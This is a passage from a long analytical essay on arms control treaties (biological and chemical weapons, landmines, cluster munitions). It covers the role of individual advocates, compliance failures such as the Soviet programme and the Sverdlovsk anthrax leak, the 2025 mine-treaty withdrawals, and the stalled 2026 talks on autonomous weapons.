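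The BWC is harder to explain. The United States could not see into Soviet laboratories and sent no inspectors, so by this reasoning there should have been no deal. Nixon could probably tolerate the risk of cheating because he still had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union then cheated, which fits the inequality, since it had a strong temptation to cheat and little chance of being caught. The theory also explains little about the mine treaty, since most parties to it were not each other's rivals.

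If Coe and Vaynman are right, the people who matter most in treaties between rivals are those who find ways to inspect one thing without seeing another. The British officials who developed managed access and whoever thought of the missile sensor did this, and they are much less famous than Williams or Axworthy.

### Who gets remembered

Almost everything written about norm entrepreneurs is open to selection bias, because the outcome of an effort determines whether people study it. People write memoirs and campaign histories about efforts that succeeded, and the Nobel Committee gave the 1997 peace prize to the landmine campaign, not to the Swedish diplomats who had failed in the 1970s. The prize also reduces a large group to a few names, since no more than three laureates can share it.

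Institutions tend to record the contributions of their own people, and neither the Nixon Foundation nor Meselson's interviewer had much reason to look for Laird. Research can be selective in a similar way. Bennett mostly interviewed people who had worked on arms control themselves, and chose ten treaties partly for their many ratifications and good compliance, so failed negotiations had little chance of appearing. Even so, Bennett concludes modestly that favourable geopolitics is essential, that well-placed diplomats can be pivotal, and that campaigners outside the nuclear field have probably sped up several treaties but very rarely started one.

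One way to correct for the bias is to follow the same person through a success and a failure. Szilard helped put American atomic energy under civilian control but failed to achieve international control in the same year. Tóth settled how seats on the OPCW's council would be allocated but later failed to get the BWC protocol adopted. Meselson also worked on that protocol, as a member of the American delegation at one meeting in Geneva. He told Statecraft that Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, had said over lunch that he would welcome inspections because the company's real secrets were in its research laboratories, not its factories. Industry support of this kind had helped the chemical treaty, but Vagelos was only one executive, and he said this after the United States had left the talks.

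None of these men had become less able. Meselson had more experience in the 1990s than in 1970, but he no longer had a friend running the National Security Council. He advises people who want to stop other weapons to "go to the top", and adds that without Kissinger he might not have managed it himself.

Some bans also had no famous advocate. A 1980 protocol to the CCW prohibits weapons that injure people with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Hardly anyone remembers who proposed it, and armies gave up almost nothing by accepting it. The BWC began with Fred Mulley, a British minister little known outside the field. Fame is a poor guide to influence, since obscure officials have succeeded and talented advocates have failed. Advocacy could still improve the odds of a treaty, but nobody can say by how much because nobody has counted the failed campaigns.

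### How long the treaties took

We can also check the stories against the dates, provided we define the starting points clearly. Here, organised advocacy starts with a joint public act, such as a petition or the launch of a coalition. A government becomes a sponsor when it first proposes the ban or offers to host talks on one.

| Treaty | Organised advocacy | Government sponsor | Signature | Entry into force | Preceding shock |
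|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1957, Pauling's appeal | April 1959, United States | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1962, Cuban missile crisis |
| NPT | None before the sponsor | October 1958, Ireland | July 1968 | March 1970 | No single event |
| BWC | February 1967, scientists' petition | July 1968, Britain | April 1972 | March 1975 | March 1968, sheep deaths in Utah |
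| CWC | February 1967, the same petition | September 1969, Soviet bloc | January 1993 | April 1997 | March 1988, Halabja |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1992, launch of the ICBL | May 1996, Canada | December 1997 | March 1999 | No single event |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | November 2003, launch of the coalition | November 2006, Norway | December 2008 | August 2010 | Summer 2006, war in Lebanon |
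| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | April 2007, launch of ICAN | December 2014, Austria | September 2017 | January 2021 | No single event |

The intervals, in years and months, are as follows:

| Treaty | Advocacy to signature | Sponsor to signature | Shock to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 6y 3m | 4y 4m | 10m | 2m |
| NPT | – | 9y 9m | – | 1y 8m |
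| BWC | 5y 2m | 3y 9m | 4y 1m | 2y 11m |
| CWC | 25y 11m | 23y 4m | 4y 10m | 4y 3m |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 5y 2m | 1y 7m | – | 1y 3m |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 5y 1m | 2y 1m | 2y 4m | 1y 8m |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 10y 5m | 2y 9m | – | 3y 4m |

Three of the treaties were signed almost exactly five years after organised advocacy began, but the shared interval probably reflects the choice of starting dates. The BWC took almost nine years if counted from the summer of 1963, when Meselson took up the subject. The 1967 petition did not ask for a treaty. The mine ban took 24 years if counted from the ICRC's meeting of 1973, and the nuclear ban took 72 if counted from Szilard's memorandum of 1945. Campaign histories tend to start with the launch that led to success and leave out earlier attempts, which makes advocacy look quicker than it was.

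The other starting dates are also a historian's choice. The CWC took 23 years counting from the Soviet bloc's proposal, but under nine counting from Bush's complete draft of April 1984. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis but more than nine years after fallout reached the *Lucky Dragon*. Only the interval from signature to entry into force does not depend on such a choice, and it mostly reflects how many countries, and which ones, the drafters required to ratify.

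Some comparisons are more reliable than the individual figures. The three bans that small and middle-sized states made without the great powers each took less than three years from sponsor to signature, while the four that needed the superpowers took from almost four years to more than 23. The sponsors of the quicker treaties had left out the governments that were hardest to persuade. The table omits negotiations that collapsed or are still going on, so averages taken from it would underestimate how long a new campaign might take.

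### What individuals most plausibly changed

The evidence that individuals made a difference is strongest for the treaties' wording, because drafts survive with names and dates on them. Aiken's promises became the first articles of the NPT. García Robles helped make certain conditions optional, which let the Latin American zone start without Brazil or Argentina. Von Wagner's three-quarters rule decides whether a challenge inspection goes ahead. One can be highly confident that these people shaped the texts, though others might have found different wording that worked about as well.

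Axworthy almost certainly brought the mine ban forward, since he set the date himself and other governments had not wanted one. It is uncertain by how much. The difference was perhaps a year or two if Norway or Belgium would soon have acted, and longer if everyone would otherwise have followed the United States into the Conference on Disarmament, which Bennett describes as deadlocked. The Australian text probably saved months. Cousins may have done the same for the test ban by helping to repair relations between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

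Claims that advocates shaped a treaty's scope deserve moderate confidence. Meselson probably made it more likely that the BWC would cover every toxin, but Smith and the State Department wanted the same result. The landmine campaigners and the African delegations kept exceptions out of the Mine Ban Treaty, so the credit does not belong to Williams or Axworthy alone.

There is little reason to believe that any one person decided whether a treaty would exist. Britain had proposed the BWC before Nixon's review began, and the CWC negotiations had continued despite a new chairman almost every year. The Mine Ban Treaty is the most likely exception, because the largest military powers opposed it, and Sweden had sought prohibitions in the 1970s without a similar campaign and failed. But even if the campaign for the treaty was necessary, Williams was one organiser in a coalition that six organisations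 had founded, and Axworthy inherited a government that was already committed to a ban.

Individuals may have more power to prevent a treaty than to create one. Bennett finds that a weak or unhelpful diplomat seldom ruins a negotiation, but that a partisan or incompetent chair usually makes progress impossible. The influence of an impartial and competent chair is hard to see in the record, because the treaty looks as if it would have happened anyway.

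## Whether the norm holds after the treaty is signed

While governments were still ratifying the BWC, the Soviet Union was expanding the weapons programme it had just promised to give up. Evidently, an advocate can get a rule into a treaty with very little effect on what states do. To judge whether a norm holds, we need to ask separately whether states have written it into binding law, whether the parties obey it, and whether it restrains states that never joined. The answers often differ, since almost every country can belong to a treaty that one of them is secretly breaking, and a government that refuses to sign may still avoid the weapon because using it would do too much damage to its diplomatic relations.

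A government can break a norm without rejecting it. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a government that lies about its weapons still recognises the norm against them, while one that openly claims a right to have them does not.

### The secret Soviet programme

The BWC has been widely accepted as law. More than 180 states have joined, and no government says it has biological weapons or wants them. So few countries remain outside the treaty that there is little evidence of how the norm affects non-members.

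Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention has been much worse. In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but mostly did weapons work. Together with the army's laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people by the late 1980s, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made anthrax by the tonne in a war. Western governments learned most of this from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, went to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992.

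Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. American restraint evidently didn't weaken the advocates of germ weapons in the Soviet Union, the country where this mattered most, although Meselson had argued in 1970 that it would weaken such advocates abroad.

Other countries besides the Soviet Union also violated the BWC. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

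### Meselson and the Sverdlovsk deaths

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city east of the Ural Mountains, killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. When the American government raised the matter in 1980, Soviet officials repeated their explanation, and the United States could not demand an inspection under the BWC.

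The Central Intelligence Agency asked Meselson to examine its evidence, and he found it inconclusive. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock. New cases also kept appearing for about six weeks, while most experts expected people who inhaled spores on the same day to fall ill within days. He also had reason to distrust official accusations. In 1981 the American government had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", in south-east Asia, and Meselson and other scientists showed that the samples were largely bee droppings.

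Meselson discussed Sverdlovsk with officials in Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 he helped bring three Soviet doctors to the United States to present their case. He kept asking to investigate on site, but he called their account plausible. Critics have held that judgment against him ever since, with some justice, because a well-known American scientist had made a cover story more believable.

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned the following year. The security police had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue and notes from 42 autopsies, which showed the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes.

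Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team and Meselson's wife, interviewed the victims' families to find out where each victim had been during working hours in early April. Most had been within a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, just before the first cases. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they lived and worked.

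From these findings, Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) that an aerosol from the laboratory had caused the deaths, that it might have contained less than a gram of spores, and that some spores had stayed in victims' lungs for weeks before causing disease. So Meselson did more than almost anyone to refute an explanation he had once called plausible. Two short visits were enough to reach these conclusions, but they began 13 years after the outbreak and needed the consent of a new government.

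Yeltsin ordered an end to Russia's biological weapons programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years because of disputes over access to military laboratories. The U.S. State Department has said since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

### Chemical stockpiles, Syria and Russia

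Eight parties to the CWC declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them on 7 July 2023, sixteen years after the treaty's original deadline, with delays mostly due to cost and local opposition to incinerators. International inspectors verified the destruction, and few arms control treaties have produced anything comparable. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the CWC, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

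Syria had also stayed outside the CWC. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count, though other estimates are lower. The United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria then joined the CWC and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force explains Syria's decision better than respect for the norm does. But the norm helps explain why the United States made the threat, since Western governments had not intervened when conventional weapons killed far more Syrians.

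Syria then broke the treaty it had joined. Its helicopters dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns. The treaty's schedules don't list chlorine, but it counts as a chemical weapon when used to poison people. In April 2017 Syria's air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which the country was supposed to have given up. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and that November Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by giving the organisation its own power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons until it fell in December 2024. Its successors let inspectors in, and the OPCW began planning visits to more than a hundred suspected sites, several times as many as Assad had declared.

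Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in September 2017. In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a woman exposed to the agent from its discarded container died that July. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers. In August 2020, a Novichok agent nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies both attacks. Inspectors who count tonnes of industrial chemicals are unlikely to find the few grams an assassin needs. No party to the treaty is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

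Other governments responded to Russia with modest diplomatic measures. In 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, with Russia's agreement, and in 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. The norm has still weakened somewhat on the battlefield. OPCW laboratories found a riot control agent in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front, and the treaty bars the use of such agents in warfare.

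### The removal of José Bustani

Inspectors also depend on governments for their budget and their jobs. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997, and its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he step down. After he refused, 48 states voted to dismiss him at a special session on 22 April, with 7 against and 43 abstaining.

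Bustani said the real reason was Iraq. He had been trying to persuade Saddam Hussein's government to join the CWC, which would have put OPCW inspectors in the country and weakened the case for invading it. American officials denied that this was the reason. The organisation did have serious financial trouble, partly because members paid late, but the timing makes Bustani's explanation credible. In 2003 the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages.

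The OPCW survived the dismissal and later, despite Russian objections, blamed Syria for gas attacks, so the dismissal did not put it under the major powers' control. But future directors know that a large contributor can have them removed.

### Landmine stockpiles and casualties

The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectorate, so the ICBL does much of the monitoring and publishes the results every year as the *Landmine Monitor*. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 and still hold mines. The Monitor lists 12 countries, all outside the treaty, that make mines or have not ruled it out, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making them. Croatia declared in March 2026 that it had cleared its last known minefield, making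 it the 32nd party to do so (Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

The casualty figures are less encouraging. The Monitor recorded about 25 people killed or injured a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, but casualties then rose again. The 2026 edition records at least 6,929 in 2025. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that this was 10 per cent more than the year before and the most since 2020. At least 1,955 people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Some 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians.

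These numbers do not measure how well the parties obey the treaty, because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and by mines that armed groups made themselves, and many of the mines are old. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war lay mines, and 1,602 for Syria, where refugees are returning to mined land. Neither country has joined the treaty, and together they account for just over half of the total. Casualties from factory-made mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, which is more troubling because those mines usually come from armies.

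Confirmed mine use by the parties' government forces was extremely rare for two decades. Yemen acknowledged one case, from 2011. The 2026 Monitor also reports use by Ukraine. Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border, which Cambodia denies.

### Five withdrawals

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before December 2025. Lithuania had set a precedent that March by becoming the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It argued that it could not give up a weapon that Russia was using freely. Twelve days after its exit took effect, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty too, and Finland moved to leave in April.

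| State | Became a party | Filed its withdrawal | Ceased to be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Five countries have left the treaty, while Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, bringing the total to 162 parties. That total doesn't reflect how much the exits matter, because the five that left were among the parties with most reason to fear an invasion, while Tonga and the Marshall Islands were never likely to lay mines.

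A policy brief from ICDS, a defence research centre in Estonia, makes the case for leaving the Mine Ban Treaty by citing Russia's defences in southern Ukraine, which stretched more than 800 kilometres, included dense minefields and helped stop a Ukrainian offensive in 2023. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders and say they would lay anti-personnel mines there only once fighting had begun. Announcing this plan is also meant to deter Russia from attacking.

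Russia's neighbours had a strong legal reason to leave the Mine Ban Treaty while they were still at peace. A party can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The clause exists to keep governments from abandoning the rule when they are most tempted to break it. In 1997 the Oslo conference turned down an American request for a right to withdraw in a national emergency. Such a right might have kept these five countries in the treaty longer, but it would also have made their promises much less reliable in a war.

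Campaigners reply that nobody can lay these mines without harming civilians. On the day the Baltic exits took effect, MAG acknowledged the neighbours' "legitimate fears" but said that using mines is never acceptable because of the harm they do during and long after a war. In the ICBL's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), Mark Hiznay, one of the Monitor's editors, says that clearing mines and caring for victims can take decades and enormous resources. The ICDS brief concedes that self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least 22 parties and more than 100 Nobel laureates had expressed concern, and that at least 80,000 Europeans had signed a petition against leaving.

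The military evidence is weaker than it first appears. The brief's section on tactics covers all landmines, but the Mine Ban Treaty has never prohibited anti-vehicle mines. Anti-personnel mines make anti-vehicle mines harder to remove, as the Americans argued in Oslo, but the fighting in 2023 does not show how much difference they made. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. The withdrawing governments can fairly answer that they have less territory to lose than Norway or Ukraine, and that they would lay the mines on their own land, where their own citizens would bear most of the risk.

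The withdrawals support the objection that states had given up only weapons they could do without. All five joined between 2003 and 2012, when an attack by Russia seemed unlikely, and left when it seemed possible. But they left lawfully, giving the notice and written reasons that the treaty requires, and they promised to keep observing the general laws of war. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the remaining parties expressed "regret" at their meeting that December. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

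### Ukraine's suspension and the American transfers

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when Ukraine joined. International law recognises a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for suspending a treaty, but the ICDS brief finds Ukraine's argument hard to sustain because governments wrote this treaty to limit what armies do in wars. The other parties stated in December that the treaty does not allow suspension.

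Ukraine therefore remains bound by a rule it appears to be breaking. It sought a legal exemption rather than simply denying that it had used mines, as the Soviet Union and Syria had denied their own violations. This is more honest, but it could do more lasting damage to the norm if others accept that an invaded country may set the rule aside.

For years the United States was the best evidence that the norm restrained countries outside the treaty. Abramson notes that, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, it had not used anti-personnel mines since the treaty, had made no new ones, and had paid more than any other country to clear them. But in late 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, despite the export moratorium that Leahy had won in 1992. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the policy that had largely confined American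 use to Korea. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to start making mines.

American restraint lasted about thirty years without any treaty obligation, and it ended when an ally badly needed the weapon. Russia and Myanmar have shown no comparable restraint in their current wars.

### What statistical studies find

Case histories cannot easily separate the effect of a treaty from a government's reasons for joining it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly obey treaties because most of the treaties they sign require little more than they would have done anyway.

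A dispute over monetary law shows how much estimates of a treaty's effect depend on the method used. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data and found that most of the effect disappeared when she allowed for the conditions that had led governments to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year by matching governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

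The broadest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in PNAS in 2022. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to be combined statistically. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

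Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They report no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. They conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

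That goes further than the evidence allows. Poirier and Hoffman write that many of these treaties either did not work or "have been insufficiently studied", which are different conclusions. To combine studies of different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, so a large effect can have a low Z if there is little data. Suppose one study finds that a treaty halved the use of a weapon, but covers so few wars that the standard error is 40 percentage points. Its Z is 50/40, or 1.25. Another finds that a trade agreement raised trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, so its Z is 4. By this measure the trade agreement looks far more effective, mainly because economists have much more data.

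Most studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, which can understate the effect of an arms treaty. If a ban also restrains countries that never joined, as the mine ban seems to have restrained the United States for a time, the two groups behave more alike. The result on transparency is also a poor guide to arms inspections, because transparency in many human rights treaties means reports that governments write about themselves.

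The team also found larger effects when studies measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations, and the attention they attract, may change behaviour more than the law does. This would fit the landmine campaign, in which governments changed policy before the treaty bound them. But the same pattern would appear if governments tend to sign when they have already decided to change.

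Studies of treaties on weapons and war give mixed results. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) estimated how inclined each government was to join treaties in general, based on its record with other treaties. After accounting for this, they still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In *Covenants without the Sword*, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco (2006) examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states killed fewer civilians if they had joined treaties protecting them.

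*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) may explain some of the difference. It found that each side's conduct in twentieth-century wars depended heavily on the other's, and that this reciprocity was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Russia has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so its neighbours were bound by a rule that their most likely enemy had not accepted.

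## Autonomous weapons and the limits of the landmine strategy

An autonomous weapon, which opponents call a killer robot, selects and attacks targets once switched on, without a person approving each attack. The operator of a remote-controlled drone decides when to fire. An autonomous drone may get only an area to search and a description of what to look for, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains.

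Veterans of the landmine campaign have led the effort to prohibit autonomous weapons, using many of the same arguments and starting in the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their effort is the most direct test so far of the landmine strategy on a technology that increasingly relies on AI. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had a signed treaty about five years after its launch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and governments have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

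### How Sharkey's warning reached the large organisations

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was known in Britain as a judge on the television show *Robot Wars*. In August 2007 he warned in the *Guardian* that armies were moving towards robots that would decide for themselves whom to kill, and he called for international rules. His main objection was that no machine could reliably tell a civilian from a soldier. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with a physicist, Jürgen Altmann, and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The committee had expertise but few contacts among diplomats, and for three years the large humanitarian organisations did not take up the subject.

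The American political scientist Charli Carpenter was studying this kind of neglect at the time. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014) she asks why campaigners take up some problems and ignore others that look just as serious. She argues that a few organisations at the centre of each network largely decide which problems get taken up. In humanitarian arms control, these were Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Smaller groups, donors and governments usually start to treat a cause as genuine only after one of these organisations adopts it.

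Carpenter ran focus groups with staff of such organisations. They talked about the merits of a cause, such as how innocent the victims were and whether a remedy existed, but also about whether it fitted their existing work, whether another organisation already covered it, who was proposing it, and what their peers would think. Autonomous weapons did badly by most of these standards. They had no known victims, they sounded like science fiction, and the people warning about them were academics from outside the network.

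By 2011 Jody Williams was worried about where drones were leading, and she raised her concern with former colleagues, including her husband, Steve Goose, who ran the arms division at Human Rights Watch. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had helped Williams run the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in the year before the Ottawa signing. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

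This sequence supports Carpenter's theory, because Sharkey's argument was much the same in 2012 as in 2007 and the main difference was who was making it. But it isn't a clean test, because American drone strikes had become a public controversy in the meantime and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty had freed the specialists' time. The theory also explains only how a cause gets onto the agenda, and autonomous weapons got there quickly and have stayed there since.

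### The AI researchers' letters

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Two years later Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, organised a second letter from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies.

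The 2015 letter argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. This argument, which is close to Meselson's about cheap germ weapons, did not rest mainly on civilian suffering. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute likewise said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can buy some of these weapons or build their own.

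The argument was less persuasive the second time. Meselson was writing about a weapon that the American military barely wanted, and he had a friend in the White House. The letters got wide publicity, but the governments they reached already expected their rivals to build autonomous weapons. The argument itself also has a problem. If a gang can make the weapon from a commercial drone and some software, a treaty between states will do little to keep it from gangs, although it could stop armies from developing better versions for others to copy.

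### Expert meetings and General Assembly votes

Diplomats held three informal meetings in Geneva between 2014 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to any party to the CCW, and it works by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's short list of guiding principles. In 2021 the group could not agree on a report for that year's review conference (Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*). The group still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons by 2023, although a clear majority of states wanted a binding text, according to the law journal article *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The United States and six allies proposed draft articles that mostly restated existing law.

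Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who had helped bring about the nuclear ban, took the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement for 70 countries. It followed this with the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. In April 2024 Kmentt's ministry hosted a conference in Vienna for delegates from more than 140 countries. Resolutions in 2024 and 2025 each won over 160 votes, and the 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York. The CCW kept the subject, but the votes put the size of the majority on record. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the one in 2025.

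On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary, and governments that dislike binding rules could vote for the resolution or abstain. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' count from the November conference, is a better measure. Even that count slightly overstates support, since Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

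Meanwhile, the expert group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, got a report through by consensus on 4 September 2026. A United Nations transcript says the report contains elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Delegates had finally agreed on a definition and some basic principles, including the need for meaningful human control (Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*). Campaigners complained that the report did not deal with weapons designed to strike people directly, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

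### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties review the convention about every five years. The conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to give the expert group a new mandate, and states disagreed over whether the group should negotiate a protocol, a binding treaty attached to the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028.

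Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

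A clear majority backed Schialer's timetable early in the week. The text then changed as follows, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

| Date | Proposed task for the experts |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November | The same, but in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
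| Friday 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday 21 November, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after negotiators had dropped the promise of a treaty from the text. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and report in 2028. Governments will decide whether to make it binding only after it has been drafted.

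The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty made elsewhere, argues that the United States and Russia got the veto they wanted over any later move to binding rules.

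The Swiss claim has some basis. In 2023 the experts' job was to elaborate "possible measures". From 2024 it was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to write the instrument itself. But at that rate, the consensus rule would allow a treaty only if the states that blocked one this November change their minds by 2028.

### Why the landmine method stalled

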